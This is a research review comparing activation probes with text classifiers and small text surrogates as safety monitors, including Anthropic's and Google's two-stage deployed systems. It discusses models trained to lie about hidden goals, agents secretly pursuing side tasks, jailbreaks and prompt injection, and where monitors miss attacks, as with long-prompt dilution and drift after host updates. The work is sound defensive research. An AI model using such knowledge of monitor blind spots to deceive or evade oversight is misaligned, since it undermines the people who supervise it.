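Sometimes the text isn't enough to tell whether a model is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having one particular goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%.

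A text-only surrogate used for both models would receive only the denial as input, so it would do no better than chance. A surrogate built for the lying model alone could learn that the model's denials of this goal are false, but only after the probe had flagged some of them.

Detecting such lies also depends on having a good probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, note that these now work well in a setting with hidden goals where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. The most powerful of the new probes is a small transformer that reads six of the host's layers.

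Text monitors come much closer to matching probes when misbehaviour shows in an agent's actions. On a test in which agents secretly pursued a second task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best text monitor that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977. That text monitor was a large language model, so a small surrogate would probably fall further behind the probe.

### What nobody has tried with a small surrogate

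No one has trained a small text model on the scores of a native monitor and tested whether it can detect a model following a hint, obeying an injected instruction, complying after mixed reasoning, or lying about a hidden goal. The small text readers tested so far had other targets. ModernBERT learned from outcomes, Singh and colleagues' classifiers predicted broad groupings of activations, and seq2feature learned features that didn't include harm. The hint and pull-request experiments allowed only one-token answers, so they don't cover long agent tasks, where an agent might read a password in one step and leak it twenty steps later.

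The forum task would be a good starting point because the labels and comparisons already exist. Researchers could run the native monitor on many anecdotes, train a small classifier on its scores, and test the classifier separately on the cases that paraphrasing changes. The classifier would probably do best where the anecdote's subject largely determines the answer, and worst where the host nearly chose the other answer, because the text doesn't show how close the choice was. For the coding agent, a surrogate might learn to recognise a tool call that contains a password, but have much more trouble detecting whether the customer's remark about an approved server changed the decision.

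## Probes and text classifiers compared side by side

Several studies have run probes and text monitors on the same conversations. None of these text monitors was trained on a probe's scores, but the results show what performance a surrogate would have to beat. If a text classifier of the same size trained on ordinary labels outperforms a probe, an operator who only wants to catch harm has no reason to copy the probe.

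### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages in four languages. Words like "emergency" and "trivial" revealed many of the labels, so the researchers trained a bag-of-words classifier and removed the messages it classified most easily. They tested on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, tool calls and attempts to provoke harmful replies.

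The host was Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers compared six ways of turning one layer's activations into a score, and chose an attention probe for most of their tests. It learns two vectors, q and v:

score = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

The vector v scores each token, and q determines how much each token counts. In one message, v gave "jammer" a high score, but q put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

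The probe's average AUROC was 0.916, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It scored higher than a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B and lower than a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The probe used roughly 16,000 operations per token, about a million times fewer than the Llama model's 16 billion. This excludes the host model's computation, since the host is running anyway. A much smaller text monitor, such as a surrogate with 1.5 million parameters, would need about 5,000 times fewer operations than the Llama model, though still more than the probe.

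The probe was weaker at the low false positive rates an operator needs. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to classify the text, caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to use alone when a false alarm affects a user.

They also trained a classifier on word counts, with more weight on rarer words. It did far worse than the probe, although removing the easiest messages from the training data put this kind of classifier at a particular disadvantage. The probe relied on individual words too. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". A text surrogate could probably learn that mistake easily.

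McKenzie and colleagues report that only 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the text monitors. They didn't give the text monitors the same examples, so a language model fine-tuned on them might have improved as much.

### How large a text classifier must be

Cunningham and colleagues offer the best estimate of how large a text classifier must be to match a probe. They trained text classifiers that used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the host's compute, all from the same family of models as the host. They trained both the classifiers and the probes on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The test set included prompts disguised in ways absent from the training data and prompts that had got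 past another model's defences.

Their simplest probe averages the activations over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long document barely changes its score. A second version scores each token separately and keeps an exponential moving average (EMA):

e_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 e_(t−1), with e_0 = 0

Here s_t is the score of token t, and the probe reports the highest value that e reaches. Suppose that 20 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The plain average of the scores is 0.07, but the moving average climbs from 0.05 to 0.79 after three high-scoring tokens in a row. A single high-scoring token would raise it only to about 0.48.

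A third probe reads the activations at a question about biological weapons added to the end of the prompt. The researchers also retrained the host's last layer as a classifier that reuses all the computation from the layers below.

| Monitor | Extra compute, as a share of the host's | Detection compared with the text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 0.1%* | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
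| EMA probe | 0.1%* | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | About level with the 25% classifier |

All the compute figures are approximate, and those with an asterisk are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. For a linear probe, 0.1% is a large overestimate, as the earlier count for Gemma 2 9B showed.

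Cunningham and colleagues describe the EMA probe as comparable to a classifier 2% of the host's size. For a host with nine billion parameters, that classifier would have 180 million, about 120 times as many as seq2feature's transformer. To match the probe, a surrogate as small as seq2feature's transformer would have to learn much more from the probe's scores than these classifiers learned from labels.

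Tests on familiar data could also make a small surrogate look better than it is. The classifiers with retrained final layers had losses as high as those of much smaller text classifiers on data like the training set, but did far better on the unfamiliar test prompts. The researchers attribute this to the larger model these classifiers are built on. A surrogate has no such model, so an operator should test it on kinds of attack that its training data leaves out.

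### Cheap first stages

Cunningham and colleagues also used each monitor as the first stage of a two-stage system whose second stage was a text classifier as large as the host. Using the EMA probe or the single retrained layer as the first stage cut total compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. The two-stage formula and the illustrative compute figures imply that a tenfold reduction requires the EMA probe to pass on no more than 9.9% of harmless prompts. The limit is 5.75% for the retrained layer, which takes more compute to run. Probes and retrained layers, which both reuse the host's computation, were better first stages than the small text classifiers at every compute limit. The EMA probe was the best choice when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the host's compute.

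McKenzie and colleagues combined the two stages differently. They sent the text monitor the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, where they expected the probe to be least certain, and then averaged the two scores. Checking 40% of the conversations this way with the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the same AUROC as using that model alone on all of them. They don't recommend this selection rule for real use. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, whereas in ordinary traffic the median conversation would be plainly harmless.

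The combined system outperformed the probe even when its second stage was a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe. The two must therefore have made different mistakes. A perfect surrogate would make the same mistakes as the probe, so averaging their scores would change nothing. An operator who can already run a probe would gain more from an independent text monitor than from an accurate surrogate of the probe.

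### Complete replies and early alarms

Text monitors outperformed probes in the most closely matched comparison. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, had Qwen2.5-32B write replies to harmful requests under two jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. Four probes read the native activations. The two text monitors were a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same 20,000 examples as the probes, and Qwen3Guard, a ready-made 4-billion-parameter guard that can check a reply as the host writes it.

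| Monitor | AUROC, complete replies | Recall at a threshold set for 1% FPR | FPR actually measured | Recall during generation | FPR during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 0.982 | 90% | 3.9% | 91% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 74% | 2.5% | 62% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 93% | 6.8% | 91% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 86% | 3.9% | 82% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 93% | 0.2% | 58% | 16.3% |
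| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95% | 2.1% | 95% | 5.8% |

The rolling probe averages its token scores over 16 tokens at a time and reports the highest average. During generation, it detected nearly as many harmful replies as Qwen3Guard. It also raised fewer false alarms, but the difference was small: the probe flagged three of 172 safe replies, and Qwen3Guard flagged ten. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation.

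The guard also raised its first alarm sooner, at a median of 3% of the way through a reply, compared with 14% for the rolling probe. In a 500-token reply, 3% is 15 tokens, so the guard was probably responding mostly to the prompt. Because Guan and colleagues didn't mark where the harmful content began, the percentages don't show whether either alarm would have come in time.

The fine-tuned text monitor nearly matched Qwen3Guard on complete replies but did much worse on partial ones. An operator who wants a surrogate to stop replies early should therefore test it on partial replies, and probably train it on some too.

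### Thresholds that drift

Every monitor in the table except the fine-tuned one exceeded the 1% false positive rate its threshold was supposed to allow, and the rolling probe reached 6.8%. In the earlier example, where one call in 10,000 is harmful, that rate would produce about 680 false alarms for each harmful call instead of 100. With thresholds set for 5%, the average probe flagged 19% of the safe replies and Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%.

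Much of this drift comes from the small sample used to set the thresholds, which contained 51 safe replies. One false alarm among 51 is a rate of 2%. Even if the operator sets the threshold at the highest of the 51 scores, a new safe reply will exceed it about 1.9% of the time (1 in 52), provided that old and new replies are alike. If the operator measured a false-alarm rate of 1% on 5,000 safe replies, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

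More calibration data wouldn't help if the traffic changed afterwards. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that use similar alarming words. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because they scored those prompts lower.

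Changing the host can also cause drift. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. Applied unchanged to distilled versions of the hosts, they flagged 38–68%. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates.

Guan and colleagues' experiment with fine-tuned hosts doesn't fill that gap. They trained Qwen2.5-14B to prefer safe replies, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 ordinary instructions, which undid much of the safety training. The fine-tuning raised the success rate of the two jailbreaks from 5.8% to 50%. Blocking every reply that the rolling probe flagged reduced the success rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

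However, Guan and colleagues passed the fine-tuned model's finished replies through the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B and ran the probe there, not on the fine-tuned model itself. The probe's host model was therefore unchanged, and the probe was in effect part of a 32-billion-parameter text monitor, which saved no computation. In a similar test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, blocking with Qwen3Guard worked at least as well as the probe.

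### SAE features and added questions

Tillman and Mossing compared several readouts on GPT-4o, for detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their plain probe read the activations at the last token of each passage. Their SAE probe took each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage:

F_j = max over t of f_j(t)

It then kept the 1,000 features whose average F_j differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear classifier on them. In the coding agent's tool call, the "sharing credentials" feature might have a value of 3 at the name of the settings file and 0 at the final bracket. The SAE probe uses this information where it occurs, but the plain probe can use it only if the host has carried it forward to the last token.

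The SAE probe usually did better than the plain one, with sentiment as the main exception. Another method adds a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and probes the activations after the question. This helped most when there were few labelled examples. With many examples, the SAE probe and the added question did about equally well, and combining them helped little. The added question uses more of the host's compute at runtime, while the SAE takes a lot of compute to train beforehand.

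Part of the SAE's advantage may come from reading every token. Taking the highest value of each raw activation made the plain probe worse, but Tillman and Mossing didn't test an attention probe, which also reads the whole passage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the apparent advantage of SAE features in earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues shrank once the comparison included attention probes.

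SAE features didn't reliably improve performance on unfamiliar data either. After training on English passages, the SAE probe transferred to other languages less well than the plain probe, while the probe with an added question transferred well. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), classifiers for malicious prompts learned quirks of particular datasets even when they used SAE features.

Tillman and Mossing found that, with the most training data, ten SAE features detected harassment about as well as the full set. This result is encouraging for surrogates because a student that predicted those ten features from text would have a far smaller task than seq2feature, which has to predict 2,048.

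### Readouts and guards built on the same model

Most guard models are fine-tuned versions of general language models. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, left the original models unchanged and trained a readout called SIREN on their activations. SIREN first fits a linear probe to every layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. It multiplies their activations by a weight for each layer l:

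α_l = (F1_l − F1_min) / (F1_max − F1_min)

Each layer's weight depends on F1_l, the score of its probe, with the best layer getting a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0. A small network then classifies the combined activations.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, SIREN's F1 was 3.3 to 15 points higher than that of the guard built on the same model. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN, which combines many layers, scored 86.7 and the guard scored 83.4. The best single-layer probe on that model reached only about 79, so a surrogate for a single-layer probe would be copying the weakest of the three methods.

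SIREN also had the advantage of learning from the training portions of the seven benchmarks, while the researchers used the guards as released. But it still outscored the guards on a set of written reasoning that it hadn't trained on, by about 11 points on average for the 8-billion-parameter models.

SIREN can also run on a model separate from the host, such as Qwen3-0.6B, where its average F1 was 85.6. This setup would suit an operator whose coding agent uses a closed model.

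### Why the rankings differ

These studies disagree partly because some harms are much easier to detect from text than others. Guan and colleagues' harmful replies contain the forbidden help in plain words, and capable text monitors detected them almost perfectly. XSTest is designed so that alarming words alone don't show whether a prompt is harmful. The best simple text classifier, trained on the same prompts as the probes, had an AUROC of 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench its AUROC was 0.640, against 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, all the probes clearly beat asking GPT-4o directly whether its own answer was wrong, which the wording of an answer often doesn't reveal.

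Good results from a probe don't always show that the activations added information beyond the text. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, the host model only processed conversations from existing datasets, so its activations held one large model's interpretation of the text but no record of how that model selected its own actions. Guan and colleagues tested the question more directly by replaying the hidden reasoning of a model that reasons before it replies through Qwen2.5-32B. Their best probe predicted a harmful reply with an AUROC of 0.696. Text monitors given only the prompt performed at chance, but those also given the reasoning reached 0.649 and 0.672. The monitors with the reasoning were also better than the probes at distinguishing harmful from safe replies to the same prompt. Most of the benefit therefore came from access to the reasoning.

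The text monitors also vary widely in size. The ones that beat probes mostly have billions of parameters, and the small ones usually lost. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, a probe on a 3-billion-parameter host had an F1 of 84.5 on a toxicity benchmark, and a T5 text classifier with roughly 770 million parameters had 82.2. The classifier lost narrowly, but it is still about 500 times the size of seq2feature's transformer. Tillman and Mossing mention one informal exception, a fine-tuned moderation model much smaller than GPT-4o that matched or slightly beat their best probes, though it was trained on a different and larger dataset.

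Differences in training data can reverse the ranking of probes and text classifiers. In their work on probes that stop early, Oldfield and colleagues found that probes beat much larger language models on WildGuardMix, but the probes had been trained on that dataset, while the language models had only been prompted. McKenzie and colleagues had to add deployment examples before their probes beat a prompted model, whereas Tillman and Mossing's probes did so without them. McKenzie and colleagues say this is because their probes had to generalise from synthetic messages to real ones and because they had put more work into the competing prompts.

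The choice of metric matters most when monitors perform similarly. False positive rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the range that ordinary AUROC covers, so a monitor can do badly there and still score well. Cunningham and colleagues instead used a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, on which rates below 1% make up half of the range. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which compares probes with three language models on records of agents at work, uses only the part of the ROC curve with false positive rates up to 10%. It also counts an alarm on a harmless step as false even if the agent does something harmful elsewhere in the same record. Counting alarms by step suits the coding agent, whose operator has to decide which tool call to block.

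Averages can also include many cases where a monitor isn't needed. As its title suggests, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) concerns harmful requests that the host would have refused anyway. An operator should check separately how well a surrogate performs on requests that the host accepts.

### Labels from a probe

These comparisons suggest when a probe would make a useful teacher, though they don't measure fidelity. In Guan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard detected harmful replies better than any of the probes, so an operator who wanted a small text classifier for similar replies would do better to distil Qwen3Guard than a probe.

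A probe looks more useful as a teacher when labels are scarce. An operator could adapt a probe with 32 labelled conversations, use it to score 100,000 unlabelled ones, and train a small text classifier on those scores. Cunningham and colleagues expect that more data or distillation might favour small models, though they tested neither. A fair test would be to train three copies of the same small classifier, one on the 32 labels, one on the probe's scores and one on both, and compare them on conversations from a new source. If the probe's scores didn't improve results on those conversations, the operator would be better off paying for more labels.

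## Monitors in production at Google and Anthropic

Labs that serve their own models can read the activations directly, so they have less use for surrogates than outside operators do. Their systems are still relevant to outside operators because real traffic differs from benchmark data in ways that can make a readout fail, and a surrogate trained on a faulty readout will reproduce its errors. Google and Anthropic each published a detailed study in January 2026.

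### Short prompts in training, very long ones in use

Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyberattacks are hard to monitor for because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks and 1,206 short harmless prompts (each under 10,000 tokens), and 41 conversations in which an attack develops over several turns.

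The test data deliberately differed from the data used for training and setting thresholds. The harmless test prompts came from a different Google product than the harmless training prompts. The test prompts were all about coding, while the harmless prompts used to set thresholds contained no coding. For the long-context tests, a program added the contents of several code repositories to a short request until the prompt approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the attack version, the harmful request was at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

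To compare monitors on one scale, the researchers used a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

Here e_i is the error rate on dataset i. The weight w_i is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

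| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
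| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |

The linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks, compared with 14% of the short ones. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and 10% of the short ones. Long prompts are hard for text monitors too, since Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three language models, missed more than half of the long attacks.

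### How a long prompt dilutes a short attack

Suppose a harmful request of 90 tokens sits in a prompt of 900,000. A linear probe gives each harmful token a score of 5 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt whose average is above 0. On its own, the request scores 5. Inside the long prompt, the average is

(90 × 5 − 899,910 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999

A prompt with no attack in it would score −1, so the request barely changes the result.

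An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but a weighting that works for every prompt in its training data can still fail on a much longer one. Suppose each harmful token counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the longest kind in the training data, the harmful tokens have a total weight of 90,000 against 9,910 for the rest, and the probe's score is about 4.4. In the long prompt, which is ninety times as long, the harmful tokens still have a weight of 90,000, but the rest have 899,910, and the score falls to about −0.45.

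The selected probe limits the competition to ten tokens at a time:

score = max over t of ( Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j ), with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

In this formula, v_j is the score of token j and a_j is its attention weight. A small MLP first transforms the activations, and the probe has ten sets of weights, called heads, which can detect different patterns. A window that lies inside the harmful request scores 5 whether the prompt has 100 tokens or a million. This design cut the miss rate on long attacks to 3%, although the probe was trained only on short prompts.

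Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because they offer more chances to cross the threshold. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, about 8.6% of harmless prompts would set off an alarm. The linear probe with a moving average, which did well in Anthropic's 2025 comparison with text classifiers, caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged about 14% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of the legitimate conversations about security. MultiMax, one of the more extreme designs, takes the highest-scoring single token for each head. A 20-head version that used this maximum in both training and testing caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

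A small text surrogate would probably face the same trade-off. Seq2feature reads short spans, so it would have to score a long prompt in pieces and combine the results. With spans of 100 tokens, the prompt has 9,000 pieces. If the prompt's score is the maximum over its spans, keeping false alarms below 1% of prompts would require a rate of at most about one false alarm in 900,000 spans, again assuming that the spans are independent. Seq2feature's per-feature detection falls far short of that standard, even on familiar text.

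The other remedy is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training took 22 times the resources. One Gemma 2 9B layer produces 7 kB of activations per token, so its activations for a million-token prompt would take up about 7 GB. Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit all their activations in processor memory, so they had to build software to swap the data in and out during training. A surrogate would train on text, which takes up far less space, but labeling the long prompts would still require running the host on them.

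### How firm the ranking is

The gap between the averaging probe and the selected one is reliable. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on validation data, and used resampling to estimate how often one design would beat another. The selected probe beat both linear probes in every resample and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99% of them.

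The ranking of the best monitors is much less certain. The selected probe beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with a language model, in 51% of resamples, which is effectively a tie. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and found something like MultiMax without human help. The error bars for the probes and language models are wide, and some of the test sets were small. The false alarm rates for legitimate multi-turn conversations are all consistent with a set of 61, in which case a single conversation would change them by 1.6 points. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms every language model, but in their results table Flash and Pro both have lower errors than any of the probes.

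The advantage of the new designs also depends on how much the data seen in use differs from the training data. On public datasets where training and test data came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any of the new designs, so an operator who tested only on such data would have no reason to avoid it.

The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Flash did. A surrogate that copied this probe perfectly would miss the same attacks, and more training text wouldn't help unless the labels came from a source other than the probe.

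### Asking a language model about the doubtful cases

Google's two-stage monitor trusts the probe at both ends of its range. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and consults a language model only in between. The first stage can therefore catch attacks without the second stage's agreement, and

overall recall = b + d × r2

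where b is the share of attacks that the probe flags outright, d is the share it refers, and r2 is the share of the referred attacks that the language model catches. If the probe flags 60% and refers 35%, and the language model catches 90% of those, overall recall is 91.5%. The remaining 5% of attacks, which the probe clears, are lost, as in any two-stage monitor.

Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the lowest error, below that of either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are again wide. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case also had a lower error than Flash. Sending Flash more than about 8% of cases raised the error, because its wrong answers then replaced correct ones from the probe.

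An operator whose budget falls between two threshold settings can mix them. If one pair of thresholds refers 4% of prompts and another refers 10%, choosing between them with equal probability for each prompt refers 7% on average, with an average error halfway between the two. Kramár and colleagues prove that mixing never improves on the best single pair when there is no budget limit.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

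Anthropic's system has a similar two-stage design but was built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A constitutional classifier is a language model fine-tuned on synthetic conversations based on written rules about what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes four successive systems.

| System | Compute, relative to the oldest system | Real traffic refused |
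|---|---|---|
| One classifier for prompts and another for replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe combined with a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system used about a fortieth of the compute of the second, but only part of that reduction came from the probe. Moving from one text classifier to two stages cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and much of that came from newer models and faster software. The rest follows from the formula for the compute two stages use per input, c1 + f·c2, where c1 and c2 are the compute of each stage and f is the fraction of traffic passed to the second. In the third system, the first stage was about a third of the size of the second and passed on 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43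 of c2, with the first stage making up 77% of it. In the last system, the probe used almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to 0.055 of c2, a reduction by a factor of about eight, as Cunningham and colleagues report.

When the first stage is a language model, replacing it can save most of the system's compute. A text surrogate with a few million parameters would have saved nearly as much as the probe, but it might not have matched the probe's accuracy.

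The probe reads activations from every layer of the host and scores the reply as the host writes it. Training such a probe is tricky because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful reply may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to suspect those too. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, giving a smoothed score z_t at each position, and then weight the training loss towards the positions with the highest scores:

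loss = Σ_t w_t × loss_t, where w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Suppose a harmful exchange has a smoothed score of −4 at a harmless opening sentence and 3 at the dangerous instructions. The weights are about 0.001 and 0.999, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the most suspicious passage, the one that would trigger a false alarm. At runtime, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it only needs one stored number.

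On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's defences, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. All three were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

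If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system calls the Haiku classifier and combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

With a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4, the combined score is −0.15, so with a final threshold of 0 the exchange would go through. The combination worked better than the probe or the classifier alone, and better than two text classifiers together. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe's mistakes were more independent.

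This raises the standard for any surrogate of such a probe. A text surrogate might match the probe on most exchanges but make the usual mistakes of a text classifier on the rest. Combining it with another text classifier would then help less than combining the probe with one, even if the surrogate alone appeared as accurate as the probe.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which records what a monitor would do without affecting users. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the second stage and the system would have refused 500, fewer than 1% of those referred. The 0.05% rate is usually compared with 0.38% for the first published version of constitutional classifiers. Two of the three text-only systems in the table had slightly lower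 refusal rates than the new system, which uses less compute than they do but doesn't reduce refusals. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so 0.05% is not exactly a false positive rate, and recall can't be measured on real traffic without labels.

Anthropic tested recall by paying people to attack the system. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No attack worked on all eight. The rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts is a rough estimate because it is based on a single success, and it could plausibly be several times higher.

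### What the laboratories run now

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google deployed against cyber misuse in its user-facing Gemini models. Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers runtime safeguards, monitoring after launch, and tests of the safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Future AGI, a software vendor, also mentions "cyber and bio screening" for Argon. Such screening can use text or activations, and we can't tell which Argon's uses from the earlier deployment in Gemini.

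The evidence that probes are used is more direct, though second-hand, for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 Anthropic model. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, a probe checks activations on all of the model's traffic for cyber misuse, and flagged conversations go to a language model trained as a classifier. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses the same two-stage design for a different harm. The safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because searching compiled programs is more often a sign of an attack.

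Opus 5 also has probes for prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to take over an agent. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who puts the success rate of attacks at about zero when these probes are combined with the model's own training and Auto Mode, a feature of the coding tool Claude Code. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures don't separate the effect of the probes from that of the model's training, so an operator can't use them to tell what would be lost by replacing the probes with a text surrogate.

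Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, came with safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, describes safeguards designed to block the same risky exchanges, but users may now search source code for vulnerabilities, as with Opus 5. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless requests. Its classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the same cyber policy as for Opus 5, the same biological safeguards as for the Fable models, and another temporary widening of the safety margin. Anthropic calls these safeguards "classifiers", a term that covers both text classifiers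 and probes.

Neither Google nor Anthropic reports using a distilled surrogate of a readout in any of these systems. The nearest case is an analysis in which Cunningham and colleagues did the reverse and distilled a text classifier into a readout. They trained the probe on soft labels from the classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, but ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about equally well.

This is what one would expect from the costs. An outside customer might want a copy of the probe but would have trouble making one, because the customer sees only a refusal or an answer, not the probe's score, and the refusal also depends on the second stage. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million ordinary exchanges would provide only 500 refusals to use as positive examples.

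### When the host changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of the host. In the earlier toy example, a tool call produced the vector h = (2, −1), and a probe with weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1 gave it a score of 0.82. Suppose an update makes the host represent the same call as (1, −2). The total falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the score falls from 0.82 to 0.38, so the probe no longer raises an alert, although the call is just as dangerous.

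A text surrogate would still return 0.82. It now detects leaks better than the probe does, but its information about the host is out of date. A drop in confidence, which seq2feature's developer relies on as a warning, can at best indicate unfamiliar text, so it can't show that a familiar text now goes through a different model.

Google DeepMind updates its Gemini Flash models often. On its *Model cards* page, the cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. These are dates of publication or latest revision, so they only approximate the release dates, but the last two are less than three weeks apart. Anthropic also had to move its probe to a newer model, from Claude Sonnet 4 in the analysis in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to Sonnet 4.5 in the production system.

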